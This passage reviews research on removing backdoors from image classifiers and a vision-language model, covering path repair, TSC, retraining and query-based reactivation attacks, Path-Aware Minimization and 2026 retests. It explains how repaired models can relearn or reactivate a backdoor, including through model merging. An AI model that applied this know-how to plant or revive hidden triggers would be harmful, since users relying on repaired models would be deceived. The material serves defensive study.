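Path repair lowered the clean ImageNet100 model's accuracy by almost 3 points, but it usually raised the accuracy of backdoored models on the same dataset by about a point. These results are hard to reconcile, because the method doesn't depend on whether the model has a backdoor, and Peng and colleagues say they kept the settings the same. Differences of 2 or 3 points in these comparisons may therefore come from something other than the defence.

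The kind of clean data matters as well as the amount. The defender repaired the backdoored CLIP encoder with photographs from MS-COCO. After TSC, the model's accuracy at matching pictures directly to class names rose from 71% to 75% on Pascal VOC, a collection of everyday photographs, but fell from 70% to 42% on CIFAR-10 and from 30% to 17% on traffic signs. Peng and colleagues suggest that MS-COCO resembles Pascal VOC and that the model forgot features it needed for the other two datasets. A defender who tested the repaired model only on photographs like those used in the repair would have concluded that the repair had improved it.

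### Choosing a point without the trigger

Zhao and colleagues do not explain how they chose the points they report, which range from 0.1 to 0.7. They generally advise choosing a network about 6 percentage points less accurate than the endpoint, which assumes that the defender can measure accuracy on a large test set. They took this figure from graphs that also showed how often the attack failed, so they could see how much accuracy they had to lose to remove their own backdoors. The graphs did not include the path-aware attack.

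The reported points do not follow this advice. The first backdoored VGG network on CIFAR-10 had 85% clean accuracy, so a defender following the advice would look for a network with 79%, but the network at $t=0.1$ had 88%. Zhao and colleagues most likely picked $t=0.1$ because they could see that the trigger had already stopped working there. A defender without the trigger should therefore expect less than 88%.

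The table applies the 6-point rule to this network for each amount of clean data.

| Clean images | Accuracy at $t=0.1$ | Change from the endpoint's 85% | Where a defender would look for 79% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,500 | 88% | +3 points | much further along the path |
| 1,000 | 83% | −2 points | further along |
| 500 | 80% | −5 points | slightly further along |
| 250 | 77% | −8 points | closer to the endpoint |
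| 50 | 63% | −22 points | very close to the endpoint |

With 2,500 images, accuracy may never fall to 79%, since it dropped by at most 5 points along the path between untampered VGG networks. The defender would then have to choose the least accurate network, near the middle. This is safe against the ordinary attack, where most networks from $t=0.1$ to $t=0.9$ resisted the trigger, but it needlessly loses several points of accuracy.

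With 50 images the rule is dangerous. If accuracy falls steadily from 85% at the endpoint to 63% at $t=0.1$, it reaches 79% at about $t=0.03$. By the Bézier formula, $w_1$ still has a 94% weight in that network, and the trigger worked on 99.93% of images at $w_1$. Zhao and colleagues do not report the ASR this close to the endpoint, so it is unclear whether the backdoor is gone. When data is scarce, accuracy drops because the path is poorly trained, and a defender who takes the drop as a sign that the backdoor is being removed will stop too early.

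A defender with so few images also has no large test set. For this case Zhao and colleagues recommend cross-validation:

1. Shuffle the clean images and split them into groups, five in their experiments.
2. Train a path on four of the groups and measure accuracy along it on the fifth.
3. Repeat until each group has served as the test, and average the results at every $t$.
4. Choose a point where accuracy is about 10 points below the endpoint's. The larger margin allows for less reliable measurements.

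They found that the estimates roughly followed accuracy on the full test set but varied a lot with 50 images, and they advise using more images. Sampling error alone explains much of this variation. At a true accuracy of 85%, the standard error is about 5 points with 50 images and 0.7 points with 2,500. With 50 images, a drop of 10 points is only twice the standard error.

The main problem is that accuracy, however well measured, reveals little about the backdoor. Peng and colleagues ran path repair on two CIFAR-10 models with 10% poisoning, one with the WaNet warping trigger and one with the SBL version of Blended. Accuracy rose by 2.5 points on the WaNet model and 2.1 points on the Blended model. The attack success rate after repair was 0.7% on the WaNet model and 99.9% on the Blended model, so a defender who saw only the accuracy would have treated the two alike.

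With a fixed $t$, a defender doesn't have to interpret accuracy to choose it, but whether this works depends on the method. Peng and colleagues use $t = 0.4$, which worked for TSC and usually failed for path repair. They use the same $t$ for both of TSC's curves to keep the method simple, since separate values would create many more combinations to test. A defender could still measure accuracy after TSC, without the trigger, to decide whether the result is good enough to use.

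The defender could also calibrate $t$ by planting his own backdoor in a copy of the model and noting where on the path it stops working. But the result applies only to the backdoor he planted. Path repair removed the white square but not SSBA from the same ResNet, so a defender who calibrated with a white square could have stopped at a point where the real backdoor still worked.

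## Backdoors that return after repair

In *Uncovering, Explaining, and Mitigating the Superficial Safety of Backdoor Defense* (2024), Min, Qin and colleagues tested whether the attack success rate (ASR) stays low after a repair. They repaired backdoored image classifiers until the trigger almost never worked, then tried to restore the backdoor. For most defences, a few poisoned images were enough to restore it, and in some cases a single image was.

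### Retraining on a few poisoned images

They used four triggers: BadNet (here a small checkerboard patch), Blended (here random noise mixed into the image), SSBA and LC. The main experiments used CIFAR-10 with three network designs, and others used CIFAR-100 and Tiny-ImageNet, which has 200 classes. Besides I-BAU and FT-SAM, they tested three other defences: ANP, which prunes neurons; FST, a fine-tuning method from the same group; and BTI-DBF, which reconstructs the trigger and trains the network to ignore it.

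Exact purification, an idealised defence, served as a reference. The defender knows the real trigger, adds it to 10% of the clean images while keeping their true labels, and fine-tunes the network on the resulting dataset.

The first test, the Retuning Attack, trains the repaired model for five more passes over 1,000 images. On CIFAR-10, five of these images were poisoned for BadNet, one for Blended, ten for SSBA and two for LC, and the rest were clean. Min and colleagues used so few poisoned images because ten BadNet images would have taught the backdoor to a clean model too. The test therefore measures whether a repaired model learns the backdoor faster than a model that never had it. The table gives the results for an 18-layer ResNet with 5% of its original training data poisoned.

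| Model | Average ASR after repair | BadNet after retraining | Blended after retraining | SSBA after retraining | LC after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never backdoored | 0.7% | 0.2% | 8.1% | 1.3% | 1.3% |
| Exact purification | 1.3% | 1.1% | 4.9% | 2.5% | 0.4% |
| ANP | 1.5% | 100% | 54.9% | 82.7% | 97.9% |
| I-BAU | 2.9% | 100% | 100% | 94.0% | 99.3% |
| FT-SAM | 3.0% | 100% | 78.9% | 72.2% | 97.9% |
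| FST | 0.7% | 100% | 99.9% | 85.5% | 90.4% |
| BTI-DBF | 1.5% | 100% | 99.8% | 68.6% | 100% |

The attack success rate after repair did not predict the rate after retraining. Models repaired with FST responded to the trigger no more often than a clean model did, yet retraining restored the backdoor almost completely. Clean accuracy hardly changed during retraining, so a user monitoring it would not have noticed the backdoor returning.

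The pattern was similar on the larger datasets, where models repaired with FT-SAM, FST and BTI-DBF had ASRs between 38% and 100% after retraining, while clean models stayed below 3%. But on a 50-layer ResNet repaired with I-BAU, retraining brought the BadNet backdoor back to an ASR of only 18%. When the attacker had poisoned just 1% of the data, Blended's ASR was only 0.8% after ANP repair and retraining.

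This experiment is more a measurement than a realistic attack, because an attacker who could retrain the victim's model would have no reason to stop at five images. The result matters to a user who fine-tunes a repaired model on data from the internet, because one poisoned image in a thousand could undo the repair. Every retraining set included poisoned images, so the experiment doesn't show whether the backdoor would return after fine-tuning on clean data alone.

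### Reactivation without changing the weights

The second test, the Query-based Reactivation Attack, leaves the repaired model alone and changes the input. A small network $g$ learns to add a faint disturbance to each triggered image, so that the repaired model responds as the retrained model would have done:

$$\min_{g}\ \mathbb{E}\Big[\mathrm{KL}\big(l_{\text{retrained}}(x),\ l_{\text{repaired}}(x+\epsilon g(x))\big) + \alpha\, \ell\big(f_{\text{exact}}(x+\epsilon g(x)),\, y\big)\Big]$$

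The first term measures how much the two models' outputs differ. The second penalises disturbances that also fool an exactly purified model $f_{\text{exact}}$, used in place of a clean model. The limit $\epsilon$ allows each pixel to change by about 6% of its range.

On CIFAR-10, the disturbances raised the ASR of repaired models by 66 points on average. They had little effect on images without the trigger, and the attack failed on clean models. Min and colleagues take the failure on clean models as evidence that the disturbance reactivates a real remnant of the backdoor. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because the second term trains the disturbances to fail on clean models. Without that term, they fooled the clean model as well.

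The attack also requires more than its name suggests. The attacker needs a retrained copy of the repaired model and, apparently, the repaired weights while training $g$. When the researchers prepared disturbances against one defence and used them on models repaired by the others, the average ASR was 32%, which is closer to what an attacker without this access could expect.

*Breaking the False Sense of Security in Backdoor Defense through Re-Activation Attack* (2024) also concludes that the original backdoor survives in defended models. In the black-box version of its attack, the attacker uses only the model's outputs to search for a perturbation that reactivates the backdoor. In another version, the attacker imitates the defence on their own copies of the model and prepares the perturbation there.

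### The straight line back to the backdoored model

To explain why exact purification held and the others did not, Min and colleagues measured ASR along the straight line

$$(1-t)\,W_{\text{backdoored}} + t\,W_{\text{repaired}}$$

With the five practical defences, the trigger already worked on more than 20% of images when $t$ was still just below a half. With exact purification, the attack success rate was at most 2% there and rose only once the backdoored model supplied over 80% of the weights. Clean accuracy stayed high along the lines between the models, so they shared a loss basin for clean images.

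Min and colleagues argue that ordinary defences stop too early. These defences move the weights just far enough for the trigger to fail, and a few steps of retraining move them back. The paper also describes the backdoored and repaired models as lying in separate basins for triggered images, but this adds little, because any successful repair makes the loss on those images, scored against the attacker's label, high at the repaired model and low at the backdoored one. The defences differ in how soon the ASR rises along the line from the repaired model back to the backdoored model.

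Every point on this line is a weighted average of the two models, so a user who merges a repaired model with the original, or with a close descendant of the original, could restore the backdoor without any poisoned data.

### Path-Aware Minimization

Path-Aware Minimization (PAM) tries to push the weights further along this line. The defender first uses BTI-DBF to reconstruct an approximation of the trigger, then adds the resulting images to the clean data with their correct labels. Each training step then works as follows.

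1. Compute the difference $W_d = W_{\text{backdoored}} - W$ between the backdoored weights and the current ones.
2. Step a distance $\rho$ back towards the backdoored model, to $\tilde W = W + \rho\, W_d/\|W_d\|$.
3. Compute the gradient of the loss at $\tilde W$, where the backdoor is stronger.
4. Apply that gradient to $W$ itself.

Suppose, as an invented example, that the backdoor adds 10 points to the attacker's label in the original model and loses one point for each unit the weights move away, while the correct label otherwise leads by 4 points. Ordinary training that stops once the answers are right would stop just past 6 units, where a small change to the weights brings the backdoor back. With $\rho=2$, training evaluates the model 2 units closer to the original, so it continues until about 8 units. The backdoor then adds only 2 points, and retraining has to restore another 2 before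 the trigger works.

The table gives the results with 5% poisoning, averaged over the triggers.

| Dataset and network | Clean accuracy before | Clean accuracy after PAM | ASR after PAM | ASR after retraining | Exact purification after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 94.6% | 92.7% | 2.2% | 4.6% | 2.2% |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-50 | 94.1% | 92.4% | 1.2% | 5.0% | 3.3% |
| CIFAR-10, DenseNet-161 | 89.6% | 87.8% | 1.4% | 4.5% | 2.2% |
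| CIFAR-100, ResNet-18 | 78.8% | 75.6% | 0.2% | 1.0% | 0.5% |
| Tiny-ImageNet, ResNet-18 | 73.1% | 68.2% | 1.6% | 7.5% | 0.9% |

Min and colleagues summarise the accuracy loss as about 2 points, but it was nearly 5 on Tiny-ImageNet, where the ASR of the SSBA backdoor also returned to 14%. These results are still far better than those of the other practical defences. Combining BTI-DBF's reconstructed images with the SAM optimiser, whose steps are not aimed at the backdoored model, did not help. The ASR after retraining was at least 92% for all four triggers, so the direction of the step seems to matter.

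The step size $\rho$ also matters. Against Blended, the ASR after retraining was 33% with $\rho=0.1$, 10% with $\rho=0.3$ and 0.3% with $\rho=0.9$, while accuracy fell from 94.0% to 92.0%. On CIFAR-10 the researchers used 0.5 for Blended and SSBA and 0.9 for BadNet and LC, but a defender who doesn't know the trigger can't choose $\rho$ this way. The researchers suggest increasing $\rho$ as long as clean accuracy stays above a chosen threshold, such as 92%.

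### Retests in 2026

In *Rethinking Backdoor Adversarial Unlearning through the Lens of Catastrophic Forgetting*, Zhu, Wei and colleagues (2026) repeated both tests on CIFAR-10 with ten attacks. The table gives the averages for several of the defences, including their own, BI-BAU, which trains the network on images altered to mimic the backdoor's effect.

| Defence | Clean accuracy | ASR after repair | ASR after retraining | ASR after query attack |
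|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.3% | 97.0% | – | – |
| BTI-DBF | 85.9% | 25.5% | 68.3% | 56.2% |
| ANP | 86.3% | 17.1% | 51.4% | 45.0% |
| SAU | 84.4% | 10.8% | 77.7% | 45.7% |
| PAM | 83.1% | 12.9% | 45.2% | 30.7% |
| BI-BAU | 84.2% | 3.9% | 12.5% | 5.8% |
| Fine-tuning with the real trigger | 87.4% | 0.4% | 10.0% | 1.5% |

SAU often left a lower attack success rate than TSC in the comparisons by Peng and colleagues, but here the backdoors returned most strongly after SAU.

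PAM did much worse than in its original tests. After retraining, the BadNet patch worked on 58% of images, compared with 3.9% in the 2024 study on the same dataset and type of network. The two groups may have used different settings, and PAM is sensitive to $\rho$. Zhu, Wei and colleagues blame PAM's reliance on BTI-DBF, which reconstructs triggers poorly when the backdoor shares features with the clean task. This explains the failure on a simple patch less well than the failures on Refool, SIG and Narcissus, where the ASR after retraining was between 70% and 83%.

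Even repairs that trained with the real trigger did not always last. For the Refool attack, the attack success rate (ASR) rose from 2.6% to 71% after retraining. The comparison doesn't include a clean model on this trigger, so part of the rise could be due to how quickly any network learns it.

Zhu, Wei and colleagues also score how closely a repaired network's internal response to the trigger resembles the backdoored network's, on a scale from 0 to 1. This score and the retraining test can give very different results. For BadNet, SAU had a low score of 0.17 but an ASR of 97% after retraining, while ANP had a high score of 0.62 but an ASR of only 3.6%. A network with a low score can apparently still relearn the backdoor quickly, so the score can't replace the retraining test.

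When the attacker trained the backdoor's features to resemble those of the target class, BI-BAU's repair still held, but clean accuracy fell from about 92% to 75%. On an image classifier built from CLIP, the BadNet backdoor's success rate returned to 55% after repair with one version of BI-BAU.

The evidence is more limited for models that answer in text. *Purifying Backdoored Large Vision-Language Models by Removing Hijacked Directions* (2026) retrains repaired copies of LLaVA, a 7-billion-weight model that describes images, on 10 to 500 poisoned examples. After two pruning defences, 50 examples were enough to restore a high ASR. The ASR rose more slowly after OrthoPurify, the paper's own method, which removes the weight directions attributed to the backdoor. The comparison doesn't include a LLaVA that never had the backdoor, so 50 examples might have been enough to teach the trigger to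 any copy of the model.

### What this suggests for path repair and averaging

Neither Min and colleagues nor Zhu, Wei and colleagues tested path repair or weight averaging as defences, and no published study seems to have applied either test to TSC or an averaged model.

One-model path repair is the least likely to keep a backdoor from returning, because even where it works it resembles the fine-tuning defences that failed the retraining test. Path repair between two separately trained models could do better, because the repaired network can lie much further from either one. TSC also moves the weights a long way, but its second stage moves them partway back, so its final network may be closer to the backdoored one than the amount of training suggests.

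Averaging moves the backdoored model along a straight line toward the mean of its partners. In the film-review example, a three-model merge still contains 3.3 of the backdoor's 10 points. Retraining would have to restore only 0.7 points to overcome the correct label's lead of 4, whereas a clean model would have to learn all 4. With six models, retraining would have to restore 2.3 points. If the user later averaged the six-model merge equally with the original backdoored model, the original's share would rise to seven twelfths, and the trigger would work again.

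These rough figures measure only how much of the backdoor remains, which may not determine how fast a network relearns it. Testing this would take little compute. Researchers could merge a backdoored classifier with two, five and eleven clean ones, retrain each merge and a merge of only clean models on the same few poisoned examples, and compare how fast they learn the backdoor. Repeating the test with only clean data would show whether the fine-tuning that most users do is enough to bring the backdoor back.
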